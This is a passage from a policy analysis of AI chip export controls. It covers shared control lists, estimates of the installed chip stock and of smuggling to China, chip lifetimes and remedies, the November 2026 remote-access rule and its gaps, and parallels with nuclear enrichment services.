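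In 2024 a larger group, including Britain, France, Spain and Canada, used this method, sometimes called "Wassenaar minus one", to adopt nearly identical controls on quantum computers. The controls started at 34 qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) if the error rate was low enough. The United States followed in September with controls on quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and technology for the newest type of transistor. It waived its licence requirement for exports to countries that had adopted matching controls, which gave others a reason to join. The European Union put many of the same items on its common list in late 2025.

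This record is good for quantum computers and chipmaking equipment but weaker for AI chips. CSIS found that no ally had a real equivalent of the American rule covering chips made abroad with American technology. Only Taiwan came close to a China-wide restriction on advanced chips. The United States has since kept revising its own chip thresholds, mostly alone.

Private agreements are also hard to check. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding on equipment in January 2023 but never published its terms, according to Rogowsky, a professor of trade and diplomacy. A company that loses a sale can't tell whether its foreign competitors are following the same rule. Rogowsky wants the G7 countries to form a permanent alliance with common lists and shared licensing data, which would restore two of the older supplier groups' most useful features.

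### Ways to keep a chip list current

Members could avoid renegotiating a threshold every year by making it rise by formula. Suppose BIS had started at 4,800 in October 2022 and let the limit double every 1.43 years. The limit would have reached the H200's level in spring 2025, several months before President Trump approved sales of that chip, and the B200's level in December 2026. Manufacturers could plan around such a schedule, and no member could block it. But the limit depends heavily on the growth rate members choose. After four years it would be about 33,400 if it doubled every 1.43 years, but only 19,200 if it doubled every two years.

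A rising limit makes sense only if the aim is to keep a rival a few years behind. If members want to stop terrorists from training a dangerous model, they have no reason to raise the limit. An H100 is more useful for training such a model than it was in 2022, because algorithms have improved.

Regulators could also set the threshold at a fixed share of the best chip on sale. A limit of one-tenth would have been about 1,600 in 2022 and would be 14,000 now. This follows real products instead of a forecast, but it gives the manufacturer some control over its own limit. Nvidia would have raised the threshold by more than half when it replaced the B200 with the B300, although the new chip was no faster on 8-bit numbers. Ratios work better for limits on quantity. The United States caps H200 shipments to China at half of those to American customers, and the same percentage can apply to any later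 chip.

Chipmaking equipment suits a shared list better than chips do, because it changes more slowly. TSMC makes both the H100 and Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the B200 and B300) with versions of its 4-nanometre process, even though the B300's TPP is more than three times the H100's. Equipment entries still need some updating. BIS defined advanced chip production in October 2022 and changed its definition for memory in December 2024. High-bandwidth memory is also fairly easy to list, because the industry already sorts it into published standards. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that American rules generally allow exports of HBM2, an eight-year-old standard, and restrict the newer ones. Controls on equipment and memory can't replace a limit on finished chips, though, because a country that can buy the chips doesn't need to make them.

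A shared list can still work for a chip club if its members use different procedures for different entries. They could agree by consensus on equipment, memory and which chip specifications to measure, as the older clubs do, because those entries should last for years. They need a faster procedure for the chip thresholds, one that no single member can block. A technical committee could propose new thresholds every few months and adopt them by a two-thirds vote, much as the Montreal Protocol's parties could tighten limits on CFCs. Exporters should also have to show the committee any new chip that falls just below a threshold, and the committee should consider memory and link speed as well as total processing performance (TPP).

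Such a committee wouldn't have to match Nvidia's pace exactly. IFP finds that developers have trained leading models on each recent generation of chips for about four years, so a rule that arrives a year late can still matter, but one that takes three years to agree on would miss most of that period.

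## How much do the chips already sold weaken a club?

Even a quick change to a club's list affects only future sales, because buyers keep the chips they already own. The installed stock, meaning all AI chips already sold that still work, therefore limits what any new control can do. Its effect depends on its size, how fast new chips outnumber old ones and how long the old ones last.

### How many chips are there?

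Researchers usually measure the stock in H100-equivalents. They divide each chip's top speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, so a Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) put the world total at around 20 million in May 2026. That figure probably reflects sales up to the end of 2025, because other Epoch AI estimates imply roughly 22 million by then.

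The total is now much higher. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of sales by company, shows that the five largest designers shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that quarterly sales had recently been growing 2.5-fold a year. If that rate continued, the designers shipped another 30 million by early December 2026, which brings the stock to around 50 million. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that total capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, which fits this estimate reasonably well.

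The figure of 50 million could easily be wrong by a third. Chip companies rarely disclose exact sales, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its estimates a margin of error of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction. The same margin on the total would put it between 33 and 75 million. Epoch AI also leaves out smaller chip designers and doesn't subtract retired chips, though it thinks retirements make little difference while sales grow this fast.

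The American share of new computing power rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, compared with 72 percent for the whole period since 2022, according to 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's customs data. China has about 18 percent of the chips but only 10 percent of the computing power, because many of its chips are weaker models.

Other counts put China's share higher. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* used SemiAnalysis data to project 4.6 million AI chips in China and 14.3 million in American hands by the end of 2025, which would give China 24 percent of the two countries' total. But the projection included 1.9 million H20 chips, and American and Chinese restrictions cut those sales short. The Federal Reserve (2026), by contrast, treats its figures for Chinese systems as a lower bound, because China publishes so little about its computing infrastructure.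 Ten percent is a reasonable working figure for China's share, but it could be off by more than a few points.

### How many restricted chips reached China?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries.

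The figure combines two calculations. In the first, Epoch AI added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists describe as diverted or missing, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this number to allow for false reports and chips that never arrived, then raised it to about 530,000, assuming that about a quarter of all diversion becomes public. In the second, it multiplied the likely number of black-market sellers in China by the likely sales of each, and got about 700,000.

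The assumption about detection matters a great deal, and it is partly a guess based on how often authorities catch tax evasion and corporate fraud. Courts have also confirmed very little of Epoch AI's list. Two unproven cases account for about 250,000 of its H100-equivalents. A plea deal supports only one entry, a consignment of 1,776 H100s from the company Hao Global.

Two earlier estimates look similar to Epoch AI's. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated 140,000 chips for 2024, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for all years up to 2025. The agreement is weaker evidence than three independent estimates would be, because the ChinaTalk analyst built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed much of the CNAS method.

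Trade records are a better independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). For another batch of smuggled servers, Epoch AI equates $1 billion at Chinese resale prices with about 44,000 H100-equivalents. At that rate, the $3.2 billion gap would represent about 140,000 H100-equivalents from Malaysia alone, or a fifth of Epoch AI's central estimate. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, also thinks its count of diverted chips, based on six months of government records, is almost certainly too low.

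If Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is right, smuggled chips are a large addition to China's computing power but a small part of the world's. By the end of 2025, China had acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents through legal purchases or from its own factories. Including the smuggled chips raises China's share of the world's computing power from about 5.5 percent to 8.5 percent. One American AI company, xAI, had about 660,000 H100-equivalents at the time.

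Legal sales under loose rules may have added as much to China's supply as smuggling did. CSIS counts 790,000 A800s and H800s that Nvidia sold in China before BIS tightened the rules in October 2023. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers delivered fewer chips, 466,000 in 2024 and 2025, but most of those were newer and faster.

### Do chips age too fast to stockpile?

Belfield argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that chips are hard to stockpile because companies need a steady supply of new ones to compete at the frontier. If he is right, a country can't protect itself from an embargo by buying early.

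A simple model can test this. Suppose an excluded state starts with a share *s* of the world's computing power, the world total grows by a factor *g* each year, and the state obtains a fraction *f* of each year's new chips. After a year its old chips make up *s* ÷ *g* of the larger total, and it also has its part of the new ones. After *t* years:

share = *f* + (*s* − *f*) ÷ *g*ᵗ

The table starts from a share of 10 percent, roughly China's.

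| Yearly growth of world compute | Fraction of new chips obtained | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6-fold | None | 3.8% | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| 2.3-fold | None | 4.3% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| 1.5-fold | None | 6.7% | 4.4% | 3.0% |
| 2.6-fold | 6.5% | 7.8% | 7.0% | 6.7% |

The first row uses the current growth rate. The 2.3-fold rate comes from an older Epoch AI estimate that covers only Nvidia's chips since 2019. If the state buys nothing, its share falls sharply at either rate, because each year's new chips outnumber all earlier chips. Its share of the capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) falls even faster. Li found that the world's capacity for this work grew 4.6-fold in a year, since newer chips are especially good at it. An excluded state with 10 percent of that capacity would have 2.2 percent a year later.

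A slump in sales would make existing stocks of chips more valuable, as the third row shows. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth is slowing, but they are not statistically significant, and buyers may have been waiting for Nvidia's next generation of chips.

The last row is closer to China's real position. Huawei made 132,000 of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents shipped in the last quarter of 2025, or 2.9 percent. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 480,000 were smuggled into China in 2025, about 3.6 percent of the roughly 13 million that designers shipped that year. Together these gave China about 6.5 percent of new supply without any licensed imports. If that continues, its share will not fall below 6.5 percent however long the embargo lasts.

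Belfield is right that a stockpile quickly loses its relative value, but that helps a club only if it actually cuts off supply. After two or three years, the state's share depends almost entirely on what it can still buy, smuggle or make. Licences could raise that share further. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the January 2026 rule could permit exports of up to a million chips. A million H200s would increase a stock of 5 million H100-equivalents by a fifth, though Nvidia has sold far fewer.

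### How long do the chips last?

Chips also break, but probably too slowly to help a club much. The best public figures come from Meta, which trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024. Over 54 days, faulty processors interrupted the work 148 times and faults in their memory another 72 times. This would be equivalent to:

(148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 9 percent of the chips a year

Some of those chips probably worked again after a restart or repair, so the permanent loss was likely smaller. Meta was also running them very hard. Even if an owner permanently lost 9 percent of its chips every year, it would still have half of them after seven years. In the model, a state that bought no more chips would have 0.4 percent of world compute after three years instead of 0.6 percent.

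Cloud companies expect to use their servers for about as long. In 2025 Amazon shortened the life it assumes for some of them from six years to five because AI hardware was improving quickly, while Meta lengthened its estimate to five and a half. These accounting estimates partly reflect when a newer chip will do the same work with less electricity. A state that can't buy the newer chip has no reason to switch off the old one at that point.

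### What an old stock can still do

A state's share of the world's AI chips can fall without reducing its ability to train models. Suppose a state holds 5 million H100-equivalents, a tenth of the current stock, and never gets another chip. At the 30 percent efficiency assumed earlier, these chips would perform about 4.7 × 10²⁸ operations a year, enough to train GPT-4 more than 2,000 times.

More realistically, the state could put 100,000 of them in one cluster, which could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 39 days. The cluster could still do so three years later if the state replaced broken chips from the other 4.9 million. The state would have lost ground to its rivals by then, but better algorithms would let it do more with the same chips.

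CSIS argues that national chip totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough chips for one company to match the leading American ones. It thought China could already assemble a cluster of 100,000 chips, as large as the biggest American training clusters of the time, and could probably build a larger one. It expected concentrating chips this way to fail as a strategy by about 2030, when training one frontier model may take millions of chips.

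Belfield forecasts a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations for that year. The state with 5 million H100-equivalents would need more than four years to complete it, even if it used every chip for nothing else and none broke. Old chips are therefore a poor basis for staying at the frontier, but they remain adequate for any task with a fixed computing requirement. Such tasks could include designing a weapon, running a surveillance system or training a specialised biological model.

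### What happened to old CFCs and enriched uranium

The Montreal Protocol stopped new production of CFCs but did not require anyone to collect the CFCs already in foams and refrigerators. Scientists call these stores "banks". Foam releases its CFC-11 over decades, and the world still emitted about 52,000 tonnes of it in 2019, roughly 15 percent of the late-1980s peak, nine years after the last deadline for ending production. Megan Lickley and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the remaining banks could delay the recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole by about six years and warm the climate as much as 9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide would.

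Controlling the new supply of CFCs was enough to put the ozone layer on course to recover, but the process was slow. It worked because the CFCs already in equipment and foam leak out over time, whereas a club that relies on the stock of chips shrinking has to wait for them to wear out.

Highly enriched uranium already supplied is a much worse problem for a club than chips already sold. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so material from the 1960s is still as good for a bomb as it was then. Newer uranium doesn't make it obsolete, since 25 kg is a significant quantity no matter how much other countries have. Supplier controls could do nothing about material already in place, so governments had to retrieve it.

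The largest effort began with a 1993 agreement between the United States and Russia. Over the next 20 years Russia diluted, or "down-blended", 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from weapons, enough for about 20,000 warheads, and sold the result to the United States as reactor fuel. In 1994 American teams also removed about 600 kg from a poorly guarded factory in Kazakhstan, with the Kazakh government's consent. Separate programmes took back uranium that the United States and the Soviet Union had supplied to research reactors abroad, often in exchange for fuel unsuitable for bombs. After three decades, the world still has more than 1,000 tonnes of highly enriched uranium.

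AI chips fall between these two cases. They lose their competitive value far faster than uranium does, but they can still do the same jobs until they break. A club can therefore mostly ignore the chips already sold if its goal is to slow a rival's progress. If it wants to prevent a particular dangerous use, those chips pose a problem closer to the one uranium poses.

### Registration, buy-back, destruction and spare parts

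A registry is the easiest remedy to start. Belfield proposes giving each advanced chip a unique identity and recording every transfer from factory to destruction. Random audits would check whether the chips were where the registry listed them. For chips already sold, the registry would have to rely on sales records and owners' declarations. Smugglers wouldn't declare theirs, but gaps in the records would at least show which sellers and middlemen had lost chips.

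Location checks could fill some of those gaps. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports that Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared timed signals with physical inspections in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than the signals did. The researchers still recommend inspections as a follow-up. Neither method brings back a chip that is already in China. They are useful mainly because catching a smuggling network prevents its next shipment, and future shipments appear to be the larger problem, based on the model.

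**Buy-back** worked for uranium because the owners agreed to it. Russia needed the money, and research reactors received replacement fuel. Chinese companies are short of chips, so they would have little reason to sell. Even at the recent Chinese price of about $110,000 for an H200, buying 660,000 H100-equivalents would cost over $70 billion, and the sellers could spend the money on more smuggled chips.

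Buying back chips makes more sense in friendly countries, where owners will soon start replacing their older ones. The United States has around 36 million H100-equivalents. If 2 percent of them leaked out through second-hand dealers, that would be 720,000, more than Epoch AI's central estimate for the total smuggled up to the end of 2025. A manufacturer could offer a discount on new chips to customers who return their old ones, much as reactor operators exchanged their fuel.

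Someone then has to destroy the returned chips or sell them to an approved user. Chips are much easier to destroy than uranium, because a shredder can destroy them in seconds. The Montreal Protocol subtracts the CFCs that a country destroys from the amount it has produced. A chip club with quotas could similarly let a buyer replace each chip that inspectors had seen destroyed. This would keep the number of chips constant, but not the computing power, unless the club also counted the speed of the replacements.

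The club could also refuse **spare parts and software** to owners of diverted chips. This would raise their costs, but probably not by enough to stop them. Repair firms in Shenzhen say they service up to 500 smuggled Nvidia chips a month, according to Particle.news' *Over $1 Billion of Nvidia AI Chips Smuggled Into China*. Owners can also take parts from broken servers to keep others running. Nvidia can withhold software updates, but installed versions will keep working, and a data centre can stay off the internet. Refusing updates would also give Chinese programmers another reason to move to domestic chips. Requiring chips to get regular permission to operate would be far more effective, but Nvidia would need to build this into future chips.

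### Is it enough to control new supply?

While the world's stock of AI chips grows 2.6-fold a year, controlling new supply is nearly enough to keep a rival behind at the frontier, because chips sold in the latest year make up more than 60 percent of all computing power. A club with a limited number of inspectors should therefore use most of them to stop new diversion, and should not delay a control because its target already has a large stock. But the club needs to keep the target's share of new chips low, and it can do little about chips made in the target's own factories.

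Supply controls are not enough to deny a state a fixed capability that its existing chips can already support, and none of the remedies can take those chips from an owner that refuses to give them up. The club's best chance to prevent this is before the sale. A chip that seems harmless because it is out of date may still be running in 2033, so the club should be more cautious about large one-off sales than their effect on market share would suggest.

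## Can export controls reach computing power that is rented over a network?

A company that can't buy AI chips can still use them in someone else's data centre. An engineer in Beijing can send data to a cluster in Malaysia, train a model there over the internet and download it, without the chips ever entering China.

### Why rental escaped the controls

American export law applies when goods, software or technical data cross a border or pass to a new user or use. In a January 2009 opinion, BIS said its rules did not cover providing computing capacity over a network, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a November 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, BIS took much the same view of software that foreigners used on an American server but could not download.

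These opinions did little harm while customers mostly rented ordinary processors. By late 2023 they left a large gap in the controls. BIS required a licence to send an advanced chip to a Chinese company anywhere in the world, but a Malaysian company could import 10,000 H100s without one and rent them all to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

The Biden administration's January 2025 worldwide scheme would have narrowed the gap in controls on rented computing power by limiting how many chips most countries could import. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* puts the basic national allowance at 790 million TPP (total processing performance), or roughly 50,000 advanced chips. After the Trump administration dropped the scheme in May 2025, a replacement took 18 months to arrive.

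The Malaysian route was legal, although people often confuse renting chips with smuggling them. The technology writer Michael Parekh goes further in *AI: Threading the US/China Needle, Without Jensen* (2026), arguing that it was "legal by design" because Washington wanted the world to build on American chips. This overstates how deliberate the policy was, since the legal opinion came 13 years before the chip controls and one administration tried to limit the trade in its last days.

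### How much Chinese companies rented

Parekh summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation that gives some idea of the scale. Malaysia has attracted more than $34 billion of data-centre investment, mostly from American and Chinese companies. ByteDance is the main customer for about $2.5 billion of hardware that Aolani Cloud has in Malaysia, and reportedly accounts for nearly 70 percent of the business of another operator, DayOne. Alibaba was planning to use Nvidia servers at a third company's site in Senawang.

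If each chip costs $50,000, including its share of the server and cables, $2.5 billion buys about 50,000 chips. If they are B200s, they have as much computing power as about 114,000 H100s. This arrangement would then give ByteDance about a sixth as much computing power as smugglers had taken to China by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's central estimate.

The total for all Chinese rentals is harder to estimate. Culper Research estimates that Chinese demand, including demand from customers outside China, produced over 20 percent of Nvidia's revenue in its last financial year. Culper is a short seller, so it profits if Nvidia's share price falls. Nvidia's own figure for China was $12.4 billion in the six months to July 2026, about 7 percent of its revenue. Nvidia also asked its cloud partners outside China to keep Chinese customers below a limit, which has ranged from 30 to 49 percent.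 This request may be better evidence than either figure, because Nvidia would have had little reason to make it if those customers were rare.

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports a suspicion that Megaspeed sold Chinese companies remote access to American chips, which was generally legal before November 2026. The company is also suspected of helping to move restricted chips into China itself, which would have needed a licence.

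The US government has confirmed an investigation but has not shown that either suspicion is true. *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026), an AFP report in the Express Tribune, gives a timeline from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments. Commerce began looking into Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia put the company on a "no sell" list, and federal agents inspected its premises in Singapore. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The statement refers only to criminal conduct that "may have occurred".

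The Wall Street Journal has also seen records in which Megaspeed arranged to send nearly $12 billion of Nvidia chips to companies in China. According to Parekh, the records don't show what Megaspeed delivered. At $50,000 a chip, $12 billion would be about 240,000 chips, so it matters a lot how many of them reached China.

The case became a political scandal in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Commerce Department of ignoring reports about Megaspeed. Within days the government had a new rule on remote access, which BIS (2026) said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

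### What the November 2026 rule requires

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, so it applies while the public is still commenting on it. It controls the end use of the chips rather than declaring rental to be an export. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced chip needs a licence if they know it will go to a data centre that supplies a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. American law also counts a change of use within a country as a transfer, so a data centre that takes on a large Chinese tenant may need a licence for chips it has had for years.

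These are the main terms:

- **Who counts as a restricted customer:** The rule covers companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. There were 22 such countries in January 2025, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.
- **Threshold:** The data centre needs a licence above 12 million aggregate TPP, wherever it is. BIS will decide applications case by case.
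- **Linked sites:** Data centres that share work over a network as a unified whole count as one.
- **Existing suppliers:** A data centre that already served such customers above the threshold has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise it may "face future export restrictions".
- **Recommender systems:** Commercial ones are exempt.
- **Five more countries:** Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files reports, which Stan says are monthly.

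The exemption for American companies applies only to the five-country requirement. An American cloud company in Malaysia can receive chips without a licence but would still need one to rent ByteDance more than 12 million TPP of computing power.

Morrison Foerster points out that the data-centre control has no *de minimis* exception, the usual allowance for foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts. A foreign company therefore can't escape the rule by building the chips into its own server. The rule also gives chip designers in the restricted countries fewer ways to get advanced chips from foreign factories, and governments that tolerate evasion risk trade penalties.

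The text uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI" because Executive Order 14434 changed the government's terminology, so an "SI semiconductor" is an AI chip.

### What 12 million TPP can do

The threshold equals 758 H100s at 15,832 TPP each. Perkins Coie's figures support that rating, since 790 million TPP divided by 50,000 chips is 15,800 each. Suppose a Chinese company rents all 758 and uses them for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. If it gets 40 percent of their top speed on 16-bit numbers, the cluster manages:

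758 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10¹⁷ operations per second

10²⁶ ÷ (3.0 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 10.5 years

Forty percent utilization is realistic for a skilled developer, because Meta reported 38 to 43 percent when it trained Llama 3. At the 30 percent assumed earlier for other clusters, the run would take 14 years instead of 10.5. Numerical precision has a larger effect, because H100s process 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Using 8-bit numbers, as DeepSeek has for most of its training arithmetic, would cut the 10.5 years to 5.3.

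A newer chip makes little difference to the result if training still uses 8-bit numbers. The 86 Rubins that fit under the threshold can each perform 17,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, they would also need 5.3 years. TPP already accounts for speed and bit length, so a data centre that replaces its H100s with Rubins can rent out fewer chips but about the same computing power. If developers learn to train large models mostly on 4-bit numbers, the time falls to 2.6 years.

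The threshold is thus low enough to stop anyone from training a frontier model at one site, but it still permits much other training. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million hours of H800 time to train V3, the model it released in December 2024. The H800 has the same TPP as the H100, so the threshold also permits 758 H800s, which could repeat that work in five months. Training a specialised biological model that needs 10²³ operations would take them four days.

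Running a model takes even less. If each H100 generates 1,500 tokens a second with a 70-billion-weight model, about a tenth of the chip's theoretical maximum, 758 H100s could serve about 57,000 people at once at 20 tokens a second each.

### Early effects

The first reports suggest that companies reacted to the rule well before its deadlines. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article, cites a Korean report that Nvidia told manufacturers to halt shipments of AI servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they couldn't deliver servers already on order. Some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips, and banks have paused loans for such projects.

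Customers or providers have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business since the rule, according to a SemiAnalysis count reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The count comes from one firm, covers about two weeks, and doesn't separate delays from cancellations. Some of the business may return once BIS starts to issue licences.

SemiAnalysis also expects Chinese companies to train their models at home and run them abroad. That would fit the threshold of 12 million TPP, because a large training run needs thousands of chips working closely together, while a company can serve its users from many separate data centres that are each below the threshold.

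### Gaps and legal doubts

Export controls may also miss training that is split across separate sites. A customer that rents 758 H100s from each of 11 unconnected data centres gets enough computing power for 10²⁶ operations in a year. If the customer links the sites with its own software, they may count as connected. But none of the 11 owners has to know about the others, and whether exporters need a licence depends on what the exporters know. This is mostly theoretical for now, because start-ups have trained only fairly small models across widely separated machines.

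The exemption for recommender systems is a more immediate problem. ByteDance runs some of the world's largest recommender systems and also trains language models. A data centre that rents it 50,000 chips for TikTok's recommendations would have to know that ByteDance hadn't switched them to other work. Workload classifiers are less reliable when the customer doesn't cooperate, and recommender systems and language models can both involve training large neural networks on the same chips.

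Another gap is that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, according to Nanos and colleagues. The rule's licence requirement applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, so it does not cover a chip that never leaves the United States. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives has passed, would extend export law to remote access.

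Such an act would also give the November rule a firmer legal basis. BIS still hasn't fully withdrawn its opinion that providing computing capacity is not an export, so its control depends on identifying an export or transfer of the chip. This is easy for new shipments but harder for a data centre that installed its chips in 2024 and has had the same Chinese tenant since, because neither the user nor the use has changed. That is probably why such a data centre risks losing access to future chips under the rule.

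Morrison Foerster also calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of past rentals contestable. Providers that relied on the 2009 opinion would have a reasonable complaint if the government now treated their old contracts as violations. It is also unclear whether a cloud provider with hundreds of small Chinese customers must count them together, because the rule's introduction refers in one place to "companies" and in another to "an entity".

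### How nuclear suppliers sold enrichment without selling centrifuges

Nuclear suppliers have long sold the use of their enrichment plants without selling the plants. Under a toll enrichment contract, an electricity company sends uranium to a plant abroad, pays for the enrichment and gets back fuel-grade material. The United States began offering this service to private customers in 1969. Plants charge by the separative work unit (SWU), a measure of the effort enrichment takes.

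A supplier would rather sell enrichment as a service than sell a centrifuge plant. Enriching a year's fuel for a large power reactor takes roughly 130,000 separative work units (SWU). Making one significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium, roughly enough for one bomb, takes about 5,000 SWU if the starting material is natural uranium. A country with a plant just big enough for one reactor could therefore make material for about 25 bombs a year. If it buys enrichment abroad, it gets the same electricity without the plant.

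In a sealed plant, the supplier installs the centrifuges as a "black box", and the operator runs them without seeing how they work. This is a compromise for customers that insist on having centrifuges. France's Georges Besse II plant operates this way, using centrifuges based on the technology of Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company. Since 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group has asked suppliers, in its guidelines, to sell enrichment plants only under conditions that prevent copying. But a sealed plant still enriches uranium, so inspectors have to check what its owner makes.

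Every AI chip is already a black box in that a buyer can't copy it just by taking it apart. Making another H100 would require a factory like TSMC's. This protects Nvidia's designs, but it doesn't address the larger problem, which is that the buyer can use the chip to train whatever it likes.

**The return of spent fuel** deals with the plutonium left in used fuel. When Russia agreed to supply Iran's reactor at Bushehr, it required Iran to send the spent fuel back. Iran could then have nuclear electricity without keeping a growing stock of plutonium.

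Renting computing power also leaves the customer with a trained model, which it can download and keep using after the rental ends. To copy the Bushehr arrangement, a cloud company would let the customer run the model but not download its weights. Some AI companies already do this when customers adapt one of their models. A developer that trains its own model from scratch would probably refuse, since the weights are what it paid for.

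Suppliers of enrichment services have also been unreliable. In 1974 the United States stopped taking new orders because its plants were fully booked, and in 1975 Brazil arranged to get enrichment technology from West Germany. Iran had invested in Eurodif, a French-led enrichment company, and expected a share of its output. France did not deliver the uranium after the 1979 revolution, and Iran has cited this ever since as a reason to enrich its own. Partly to answer such complaints, the IAEA set up a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan. The reserve received its first material in 2019, and a country that loses its usual supplier for political reasons can apply to buy from it.

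### A rental can be cut off, if the provider knows its customer

A cloud company can monitor a customer's bill and close the account, whereas a chip seller loses nearly all control at delivery. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million H100-hours at 40 percent efficiency, which would cost $175 million at an illustrative price of $2.50 an hour. The run would take almost five months on a cluster of 20,000 H100s, so a provider that discovers a false identity in the third month can still stop it. The customer may have saved a copy of the half-trained model by then, but it would have to find another 20,000 chips to finish training.

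These controls depend on the provider finding out who the customer is. The November rule requires data centres to look into direct and indirect ownership. An openly owned subsidiary is easy to classify, because the test is where its ultimate parent has its headquarters. A shell company is harder, because it might have a Singapore address, a local director and an owner who holds the shares for someone else. The customer might also be a real start-up that trains models under contract for a Chinese client. The rule covers computing power supplied "to or for" a restricted company, so it would cover this work, but the provider may never see the contract.

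In September 2025 BIS also extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to businesses at least half owned by those companies. It suspended the change that November, and *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension to 10 January 2027. Until then, a blacklisted company's subsidiary outside China can escape the blacklist, although the remote-access rule still applies to it if its ultimate parent is Chinese.

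Cloud companies can nonetheless check customers more easily than chip exporters can. Every day they see who pays, where people log in from and how many chips they use. Renting 758 H100s for a year would cost about $17 million at the same price. Few customers spend that much, and one with no products, no known investors and a two-year-old address should stand out. A provider can ask such a customer for audited accounts without reading any of its data or code.

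A provider may not want to check its customers closely. DayOne would have little business left if it turned ByteDance away, and a provider in that position has a reason to accept a weak explanation, so someone else needs to make sure the checks are done. In 2024 BIS created a scheme to approve foreign data centres in advance, which would let them receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that operators might have to give BIS details of their customers and security, and that the host government would also have to give assurances.

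A club of supplier states that approves data centres in this way can also withdraw its approval. While the world's computing power grows 2.6-fold a year, a data centre that can't get new chips will soon have little to offer customers. Most operators would therefore fear losing approval more than a fine.

### Renting chips and calling a finished model

A customer can also pay to query a model that someone else has trained and runs, without access to the chips or the weights. People call all these arrangements "using AI in the cloud", but the supplier keeps very different amounts of control in each.

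| What the customer pays for | What it can keep | What the supplier can stop later | Nearest nuclear arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | The chips, and every model it trains | Repairs, updates and further sales | Buying a centrifuge plant |
| Rented chips | Every model it trains | Further use of the chips | Buying enrichment as a service |
| Answers from a finished model | The answers | All further answers, or those on certain subjects | Buying electricity from a reactor abroad |

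A company that runs a finished model can refuse a question about nerve agents, answer one about hospital scans, and look for suspicious patterns across many requests. A company that only rents out chips usually can't tell such uses apart. The model's operator still needs to know its customers, and ownership is a useful test here too. Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused to provide its models to companies that are more than half owned by firms from places it doesn't serve, such as China.

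The control is imperfect, because users can disguise dangerous questions and train their own models on the answers. But for customers who only need to use AI, a finished model provides most of the benefit while letting the club keep most of the control. Selling them chips would give them a capacity to develop AI that they don't need.

### Should a club sell services in place of equipment?

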